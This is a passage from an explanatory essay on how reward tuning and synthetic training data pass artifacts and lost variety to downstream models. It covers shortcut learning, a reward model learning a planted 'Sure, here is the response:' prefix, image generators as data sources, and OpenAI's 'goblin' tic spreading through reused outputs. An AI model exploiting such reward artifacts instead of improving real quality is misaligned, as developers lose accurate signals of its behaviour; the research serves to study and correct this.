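Their experiments used images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three datasets of faces and animals. Models trained first on balanced synthetic images and then on real images were at least as accurate on the worst-off subgroup as models trained on the mixture, and in one setting they were over 10 percentage points more accurate. This fits the theory, but finishing on real images could also help for other reasons. The experiments also didn't compare generators before and after reward tuning, so they are evidence about generated images in general rather than about reward artifacts.

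### Preferred answers from one model, rejected answers from another

The problem can appear in its purest form in the data used to train reward models. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets into three types. In the first, both answers come from the same model and a reward model picks the better one. In the second, the answers come from different sources and a reward model or AI judge picks. In the third, the developers assume that the stronger model's answer is always better, so every habit of that model predicts the preference, whether or not it is related to quality.

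Suppose the stronger model has been reward-tuned and opens 21% of its answers with a compliment, while the weaker one does so 2% of the time. When exactly one answer in a pair has a compliment, that answer is preferred 93% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. But developers will use the reward model to compare answers from a single generator, where a compliment is little or no evidence of which answer is better.

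This route can also make the artifact more common than it was in the source. Suppose a new generator compliments users 2% of the time and the reward model has learned exactly that 2.6-point lead. By the odds formula from the previous section, tuning with $\beta=1$ raises the new generator's rate to 21%, the same rate it would have reached by imitating the stronger model. With $\beta=0.5$ the rate reaches 78%, and with $\beta=0.1$ nearly every answer opens with a compliment. The rate can exceed the source's because the reward model turns the difference in rates into a bonus, which the next round of tuning can exploit more strongly when $\beta$ is smaller.

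### Which cue a network uses

A network doesn't necessarily use every cue that carries information. Geirhos and colleagues, who grouped many earlier findings under the name "shortcut learning", give a toy example in which they trained a standard fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size or position. People would use shape, but the network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

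A model's architecture can prevent it from learning a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned this one, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a similar example with handwritten digits, in which even digits had a white patch in one bottom corner and odd digits had it in the other. A location-sensitive network learned to use the patch and did poorly once the patch's position was random. A network that processed pieces of the image separately and then combined them was unaffected. So an artifact may harm one downstream model but not another trained on the same data.

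How much a network relies on a cue depends on how easy the cue is to learn as well as how predictive it is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity. It finds that nonlinear networks rely on available cues more than linear networks do, and that this bias is stronger in deeper networks.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a toy model that puts the two together. Each example has a true cue of strength $\beta_c$, which always matches the label, and a spurious cue of strength $\beta_s$, which matches it with probability $\alpha$. The spurious cue dominates early learning when

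$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

For a linear model that starts from zero, the two sides are proportional to how fast the two weights grow in the first training step. If the spurious cue matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the true one. The artifact in the rare-class example matches the label on 76% of the training items, so it would need to be about 1.9 times as strong.

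Reward artifacts seem to meet that condition easily. A fixed opening phrase, for example, is much easier to detect than a mistake in a proof. There is also reason to expect artifacts to be easy to learn because a learned reward already responded to them. A feature that one network learned easily is probably easy for a similar network to learn, though this is a guess until someone tests it.

Learning an easy cue can also hinder learning a harder one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, by itself, matches the label in most examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, those examples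 barely change its weights, so it barely learns the true rule.

As exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions, even when there would be enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. When the exceptions are a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports the same pattern, in which easier spurious features slow the learning of the true one and remain in the network's internal representation afterwards.

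More data helps with only some shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The learner ends up with the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits that describe the rule and the extra bits for each label it predicts imperfectly.

Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits to encode each label, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.05 extra bits per label. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 3,600 examples, and the true rule does after that. Now add a subtle cue that takes 10,000 bits to describe and no extra bits per label on the training distribution. Past 180,000 examples, the cue gives the shortest total description of the three, even if it is useless on any other distribution.

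Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with color as a simple shortcut and a watermark as a complicated one. The networks switched between cues in the order that the theory predicts. This matters for synthetic data, which is cheap to produce in bulk, because a large enough dataset could lead a network to learn a faint generator fingerprint that it would not learn from a small one.

### Checking the model as well as the data

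A strong correlation in the data is therefore only a reason to suspect a shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the edit test for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that predict a label in each half of the data separately. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and another model checks the rewrite. The researchers measure how far the classifier's prediction moves.

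They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The filter selected ten patterns, such as heavy word overlap between the sentences or a negation in the second one. BERT, a language model fine-tuned on this data as a classifier, relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six.

When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the associated label were ten times as high as when this pattern was absent, but neither model used the pattern. A researcher who looked only at the data would probably have put it near the top of a list of suspected spurious features.

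The sentiment results are a useful check on the method. The filter again found ten predictive words or phrases in each of two sets of reviews, with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of the twenty appeared often enough to test, and removing them had no significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviews express their sentiment through sentiment words. A rewrite that preserves the sentiment without those words has to express it in some other way, which BERT can use instead. These results come from a single training run of one model, so I wouldn't rely on them too heavily.

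When an example contains several patterns, the procedure usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes. Rewriting may also change something nobody was checking. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. The method can only find patterns that can be written as a short program, which probably excludes a generator's overall style.

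### Reward models that respond to the artifact

For reward models, the cleanest evidence comes from an artifact that researchers planted themselves. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in a large set of preference pairs, then trained a reward model on these pairs. For each test prompt, they sampled 8 or 64 new answers, added the same prefix to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and had the reward model pick the best.

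The reward model picked answers with the prefix more often than the prefix appeared in the samples. Because the researchers had assigned the prefix at random, better content can't explain this. If 5% of the samples have the prefix, a reward model that ignored it would pick a prefixed answer 5% of the time. One that always picked a prefixed answer when one was available would do so 34% of the time with 8 samples and 96% with 64. A second reward model, trained on extra pairs designed to break the link between features like the prefix and the preference, was less affected.

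This experiment shows that a reward model can learn a meaningless feature from a minority of its training examples and that selection then amplifies it. But the prefix was unusually easy to learn because it was always the same string and the researchers never added it to a rejected answer. An artifact from a real generator would vary more and would appear in both chosen and rejected answers.

Ordinary training doesn't correct such an error because the comparisons don't record why an answer won. Length is a real example. In the data Liu and colleagues started from, about 60% of the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones.

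Existing reward models show a similar dependence on features that no one planted. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The researchers also had a model rewrite correct math solutions at nearly three times the length. An older reward model favored the long versions, while several newer ones penalized them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

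Fein and colleagues also measured something closer to a generator's whole style. For each of ten language models, they compared an answer's probability under that model with its typical probability under the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model can be said to be in that model's style. They then compared these measurements with the scores the five reward models gave 4,800 answers.

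The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Some were positive and others negative. Squaring them suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4–16% in the strongest cases.

I think this is suggestive rather than conclusive. Nobody edited the style while holding the content fixed, so a reward model might favor answers in one model's style because that model writes better answers. But the result is what one would expect if preference datasets often pair a strong model's answers with a weaker model's, and reward models learn to recognize the strong one. (Whether AI judges favor students trained on their own outputs is a related question with its own literature.)

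### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Generative language models can also learn shortcuts from their inputs. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a prompt's syntax and its subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 facts, such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, so the pattern indicated what kind of answer to produce.

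They then varied the wording and the pattern separately. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer 94% of the time with the original wording. Replacing key words with their antonyms, which should have made that answer wrong or meaningless, lowered the rate only to 93%. Using a pattern from a different subject area, with the same names in it, cut the rate to 40%. This last comparison is the important one because changing the pattern wouldn't have mattered so much if the model had simply memorized that Paris goes with France.

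When the researchers filled the familiar pattern with random words, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time. The paper's most striking example, in which a model still answered "France" to the prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was therefore not typical. The shortcut persisted much more often when the prompt's meaning was reversed than when its words were random.

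Results on existing instruction data were more mixed. On tweets labeled for sentiment, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from a different domain. Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%, which is too low to support much of a conclusion. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, and Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

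None of this involved a reward-tuned generator. But a generator that settles into one high-scoring phrasing for medical questions and another for legal ones would create the same kind of link in its training data, even if every example were correct and well written. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the syntax within each domain. Variety across the whole dataset wouldn't be enough, because a dataset can contain hundreds of sentence patterns and still have only one per domain.

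## Lost variety as a separate inheritance

Reward tuning can harm a downstream model by removing some kinds of output as well as by adding artifacts. Suppose a classifier has to tell two species of fish apart by length. Real fish of the first species range evenly from 20 to 40 cm, and those of the second from 40 to 44 cm. A generator that favors typical specimens produces the first species only at 29–31 cm and the second only at 41–43 cm. Every synthetic fish is realistic and correctly labeled.

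Any cutoff between 31 and 41 cm separates the synthetic fish perfectly, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the correct cutoff of 40 cm. A classifier that puts the cutoff in the middle of the gap, at 36 cm, will mislabel the 20% of real fish of the first species that are longer than that. It will still get 100% on new synthetic fish, and so will a classifier trained on real fish. The sign of a narrow synthetic training set is therefore that models trained on it do badly on real data, even though models trained on real data do well on it.

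### How a reward can narrow the output

The tilting formula shows one way for a reward to remove variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts evidence that annotators favor answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the competing answers are equally correct. Suppose a reward model learns this taste for the conventional accurately, so that the reward is $\alpha\log p_0(y)$ and the answers are otherwise equal. Then the best generator is

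$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha\log p_0(y)/\beta}\;=\;p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha=\beta$, tuning squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rarer one falls to about 1.2%. If they start at 99% and 1%, it falls to about 0.01%.

### Density and coverage

To measure this kind of loss in images, researchers often use two scores that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced. A neural network first converts every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images become nearby points. Around each of the $N$ real images, the researchers draw a sphere $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbor. They then check where the $M$ generated images $Y_j$ fall:

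$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,Y_j\in B_i\,],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,\text{some }Y_j\in B_i\,].$$

Density is the average number of real neighborhoods that a generated image falls into, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighborhood. If the generated and real images come from the same distribution, the expected density is 1 and, with $k=5$ and 10,000 images of each kind, the expected coverage is about 0.97. Density can exceed 1 when generated images crowd into a region where real images are closely packed. High density with low coverage suggests that the generated images have clumped together, while low values of both suggest that they have moved away from the real images.

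Coverage can miss a severe loss of variety. In a toy test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), it stayed at 1 even when the generated points were much less spread out than the real ones. This can happen because, in a space with many dimensions $D$, two random points from a standard Gaussian are about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{D}$ from the center. If a generator produced only the central point, that point would therefore be inside the neighborhoods of almost all real points, and the generator would get nearly full coverage.

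Its density would be close to $N/k$, which is enormous, so density and coverage need to be read together. But *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows. High coverage is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, though a low score is decent evidence of a gap.

### Thirteen image generators as sources of training data

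*When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports the largest test of how image generators have changed as sources of training data. The researchers had each of thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, or 100,000 images per model. In the main condition, the prompt was just the class name. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each model's images and tested it on 50 real photographs per class. A ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 real photographs instead got 73.0% right.

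| Generator | Released | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
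| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced the best training data and one of the two newest produced the worst, even though the newer models follow prompts better and score higher on the usual benchmarks. The paper slightly overstates this trend by calling it a consistent decline. Without the three models it labels as distilled (the two Turbo models and Flux-schnell), average accuracy by the generators' release year was 45.5 for 2022, 30.5 for 2023, 29.6 for 2024 and 17.3 for 2025. Accuracy barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and the 2022 average comes from only one generator and the 2025 average from two.

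The last column shows that the classifiers did learn. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures got 97.9% on new pictures from Qwen-Image and 9.9% on photographs. The researchers also found that classifiers trained on photographs handle the synthetic images well, which is the same asymmetry as in the fish example. The generated objects are mostly recognizable, but the set as a whole doesn't show where one class ends and another begins.

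Generators with higher coverage and lower density tended to produce better training data. Many of the poor ones had high density, which suggests that their images cluster together. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead scored low on both, so their problem looks more like a shift in style or content. Sample images from newer models often show the object centered against a plain or blurry background.

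### Richer prompts bring back some of the variety

In a second condition, a language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators received the class name plus that description. A prompt for a golden retriever might mention the low camera angle, the collar and the falling snow. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy on photographs improved, especially for generators that had done badly with class names alone.

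The weights were the same in both conditions, so the newer generators can still produce much of the missing variety, but they don't when the prompt leaves the details open. In a further test, the researchers used only 100 descriptions per class and generated five images from each. The generators that had gained most from descriptions declined most, which is further evidence that their variety comes largely from the prompt and much less from random sampling.

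This fix has limited use because the descriptions came from the real photographs that synthetic data is supposed to replace, so they carried information about the real distribution into the prompts. They also did little for fine detail.

### Texture and fine detail

To find out which parts of the images were at fault, the researchers trained classifiers on altered versions. One classifier saw only depth maps, which keep shapes and layout but discard color and texture. Another, BagNet, saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches, which contain texture but almost no overall shape. In each case, they compared synthetic training data with real data altered the same way. The gap between synthetic and real data was smaller for depth maps than for ordinary images and considerably larger for patches.

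Filtering the images by spatial frequency gave a similar result. Low frequencies carry broad regions of light and color, while high frequencies carry edges and fine grain. Synthetic images replaced real ones much better at low frequencies than at high ones. Detailed descriptions improved shapes and low frequencies but hardly changed texture.

The problem also appears in object detection and segmentation. The researchers trained object detectors on five of the synthetic sets, using another model to outline the objects. Average precision, which measures how accurately a detector finds and locates objects, was 20.2 with real training images, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 11.0 with Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the overlap score fell from 49.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.6 with Qwen-Image. These tests reused the images from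 the main experiment, so they show that the same datasets are bad for several purposes but aren't independent evidence about the generators.

### Why the decline can't be pinned on reward tuning

Tuning for beauty may explain these results, since *When Pretty Isn't Useful* describes the newer generators' distributions as centered on aesthetics. The experiment can't confirm this, because it never varies preference tuning by itself, and the thirteen generators also differ in architecture, training images, captions and distillation.

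Distillation here means training a student to generate an image in about four steps instead of the roughly fifty its teacher takes. In all three pairs in the table, distillation alone made the images worse training data. Accuracy fell from 30.5% with the teacher's images to 10.3% with the student's for SDXL, from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 19.3% to 16.1% for Flux.

Image decoders explain part of the lost detail. The researchers compressed and decoded their real photographs, trained models on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. When the models used only high frequencies, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%, depending on the decoder. On complete images, it fell by only two or three points. The three decoders, taken from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, gave almost the same results. Decoders therefore partly explain why all generated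 images lack realistic detail, but these three can't explain why Flux makes much worse training data than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Even the polished look can arise without any reward. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) changed only the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. They generated 1.2 million training images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the default setting of 7.5, and another 1.2 million at 2.5. Lowering the setting raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images from 26.3% to 43.4% on real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs dropped from 72.2% to 59.2% on the generated images, because the more varied ones were harder to recognize.

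At the default setting, the images were well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed. That sounds a lot like the oversaturated style that appeared when Hong and colleagues tuned a generator on human preferences, but here the weights never changed. Someone who saw only the images could easily mistake the style for a result of tuning.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* used a low guidance scale of 2.0 for every generator, which removes the crudest version of this problem. But the same scale can have different effects in different generators. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) settled on guidance ranges of 1.5 to 10 for Stable Diffusion, 1 to 2 for Google's Imagen and 0.1 to 1 for Muse.

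Their study also offers a rival explanation for the gap between synthetic and real training data: the generators can't draw certain concepts at all. More variety doesn't help if the images no longer show the class. As Fan and colleagues raised the guidance scale, accuracy first improved and then fell, and Marwood and colleagues got poor results at a scale of 1, where many images were incoherent. But missing concepts probably aren't the main reason for the decline since 2022, because classifiers trained on photographs recognize the newer generators' images without much trouble.

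Marwood and colleagues also note that ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, so a generator that draws other kinds of jug loses accuracy even if its output is varied. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a text-to-image generator on ImageNet, and classifiers trained only on its output reached 65–69% accuracy on real photographs. Their setup isn't directly comparable, but the result suggests that much of the gap comes from a mismatch between the generator's images and ImageNet's, which fine-tuning can correct.

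### The missing experiment

Reward tuning can reduce the variety of an image generator's outputs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) provides direct evidence by comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after tuning. Recall, a measure related to coverage and calculated here against the untuned model's outputs, fell from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.3. The Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct kinds of image in a set, fell from 94 to 44–48. The reward roughly doubled. The study measures variety in the images and doesn't train a classifier on them.

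Optimizing for a reward doesn't always reduce variety. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimizes the random noise a generator starts from. After 800 training steps on a single reward, images for the same prompt differed from one another as much as before, and two general quality scores had improved. The test compared eight images per prompt, so it doesn't show whether 500 pictures of herons would cover the ways herons look. But it suggests that variety depends on the optimization method as well as the reward.

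One set of experiments shows that reward tuning can reduce variety, and another shows that a lack of variety can ruin training data. A limited literature search found no study that trained downstream models on outputs from generators that differed only in reward tuning. Such a study may exist, but without it the claim that reward tuning caused the decline is an inference.

The experiment would not be especially hard. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes suitable pairs of models. The model's developers applied DPO to base models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. They then asked people which version's images they preferred on 128 prompts. A researcher could instead generate one full training set with the add-on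 and another without it, keeping the prompts, guidance, number of steps and decoder the same.

### Base and instruction-tuned text generators

For text, the closest available comparison is between a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model. This comparison removes differences in architecture and pretraining data, but it doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning causes the larger loss of variety in some model families, while DPO does in others. In its own experiments, supervised fine-tuning could also increase variety when a model started out too narrow.

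Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *EPSVEC* while developing a way to generate synthetic versions of private text. Their method computes the average difference between a model's internal activations on real and synthetic text, adds noise to protect privacy, and uses the result to steer generation toward the real style. They produced 2,000 texts per dataset with each version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained BERT to classify them and tested it on real text. MAUVE, in the table below, measures how closely the synthetic texts as a whole resemble the real ones.

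| Real texts | MAUVE, instruction-tuned | MAUVE, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned (%) | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, real training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 8.4 | 72.3 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.8 | 62.9 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 93.6 |
| BioRxiv abstracts | 35.8 | 62.2 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| Reviews of conference papers | 11.9 | 33.0 | 67.6 | 66.4 | 73.2 |

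The base model's texts were much closer to real text in every case, but they produced a clearly better classifier only for Yelp. Elsewhere the instruction-tuned model's texts worked as well or slightly better. These small differences can also reverse. On IMDb without the steering, and with the same two sample texts in the prompt, the classifier trained on the base model's data scored 86.3% and the one trained on the instruction-tuned model's data scored 84.4%.

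This is surprising because the texts show the same warning sign as the images. A BERT classifier trained on real conference reviews correctly identified whether a review recommended acceptance for 73.1% of real reviews, 78.7% of the base model's reviews, and 92.3% of the instruction-tuned model's. The instruction-tuned model seems to leave out the lukewarm reviews that make the task hard.

The fish example suggests why this might do little damage. If the second species ranged from 40 to 60 cm, typical specimens of the two species would be about 30 and 50 cm long, and the midpoint would be 40 cm, the correct boundary. Similarly, clearly positive and clearly negative reviews may be enough to place the boundary between two opposed classes fairly well. This is less likely to work with 200 kinds of object, some much more varied than others. BERT's earlier training on a great deal of real text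 may also have helped, since the image classifiers learned only from synthetic pictures. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the object detectors started from a network trained on ImageNet and still did badly.

### Drafting with a base model and refining with a tuned one

Base models, however, make more mistakes than instruction-tuned models and drift off the task more. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of model. A base model is given three examples and writes a draft, such as a school math problem with its solution. An instruction-tuned model then corrects and clarifies each draft separately, with instructions to keep its theme.

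Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced much less varied outputs than the base model. When asked for messages from 20 online discussion groups, it covered 14 of the groups in 500 attempts, while the base model covered 19. For math problems, the average similarity between two items was 0.421 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.313 for the base model. Refining the base model's drafts barely changed their average similarity, which was 0.305 afterward.

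Variety alone helped little. Across six tasks, fine-tuning on the 70B base model's raw output beat fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned model's output only on math, by 22.4% to 17.8%. Another table in the same paper gives the instruction-tuned figure as 22.4%, which would make it a tie. Fine-tuning on refined drafts did better on some tasks, reaching 29.8% on math and 79% on medical questions, compared with 73% on medical questions using either model's output alone. It did no better on others, such as predicting the output of code.

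Replacing only the first stage gives the most informative result. When the instruction-tuned model wrote the math drafts as well as refining them, accuracy fell from 29.8% to 25.4%. With GPT-4o as the refiner, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 30.8%. This is fairly good evidence that the base model's drafts contribute something that refinement can't add later. With 500 test questions, though, each gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

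The method also shows how generated texts can regain variety and still contain artifacts. The base model restores a wider range of subjects, but a tuned model then rewrites every item and may add its own stylistic habits to all of them. Zhu and colleagues measured the similarity and realism of the refined texts but did not check for those habits.

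## Habits of style copied from a rewarded teacher

When a tuned model writes or rewrites a training set, the next model learns its habits along with its content. The earlier example of the compliments showed this for a single habit, and the same holds for all of a teacher's habits at once. For a prompt $x$, let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution over answers and $p_S$ the student's. The student's average loss on the teacher's answers is

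$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S).$$

The student cannot change the entropy $H(p_T)$, which measures how varied the teacher's answers are, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher completely, including its bad habits. If developers filter the answers first, the loss is lowest when the student matches the filtered distribution, including any bad habits that remain.

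Frequent habits influence the student's training most. Suppose the teacher opens 21% of its answers with a compliment and the student 2%. That gap adds 0.32 to the student's average loss per answer. If the teacher also makes some odd mistake in one answer in 1,000, and the student makes it in one in 10,000, that gap adds only 0.0014, about 230 times less. A small or briefly trained student will probably pick up the compliments long before it picks up the teacher's rarer habits.

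### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a rewarded habit spreading in a deployed product. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) asked for playful language. One reward in reinforcement learning encouraged this personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

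GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers containing them higher.

This comparison isn't an edit test, so the answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. "Goblin" could at first have been reinforced only because it tended to appear in playful answers, although OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded the creature metaphors themselves.

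The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the word rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The odds formula would give this result if training had multiplied the word's odds by a similar factor in every context. A rare word's frequency can grow by the same proportion everywhere and still be far higher under Nerdy.

Everything described so far could happen inside a single model, but OpenAI infers that reusing the model's outputs made the tic worse. Playful answers containing the tic became fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them became more likely to produce it. Two measurements support this. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.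 GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

But OpenAI doesn't report how many such examples there were, how many came from rewarded outputs, or what GPT-5.5 would have done without them. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. Reused outputs are a plausible explanation for at least part of the increase. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with the creature examples removed and everything else unchanged.

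OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. By the figures above, retiring the personality would cut mentions by about two-thirds without changing the model's weights, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it added an instruction instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

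### How far a copied word spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads in an experiment motivated by the goblin case. They had a language model answer varied requests and always include the word "goblin", then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The teacher's habit came from a prompt rather than a reward, but the student models imitate it in the same way.

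After training on examples that all carried the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned them in 60.1% and 50.5%. Training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt had a much more local effect, with a mention rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

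The researchers attribute the difference to how close a training prompt is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. They measured this from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Across four behaviors and 15 prompts, habits learned under prompts far from the default stayed more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried penalizing changes to how the model behaves without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

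These results suggest that reusing outputs could do more damage than the original reward. A reward that applies only under an unusual persona may produce a habit mostly confined to that persona. If developers then put those outputs into a general fine-tuning set with a bland system prompt, the student learns the habit as part of its default behavior. Each step has some evidence behind it, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, and Zhao and colleagues worked with small models.

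### Getting closer to the teacher and further from the truth

Copying a teacher is still worthwhile when the teacher is better than the student. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can copy too much. Researchers usually can't measure how far a student is from the ideal distribution of answers, so the team used a third model, the oracle, to define that distribution.

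The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million. Both first trained on a limited set of the oracle's answers (25,000 for news summaries). The student then trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 prompts, using no more of the oracle's answers. On separate prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy) and from the oracle (the real goal).

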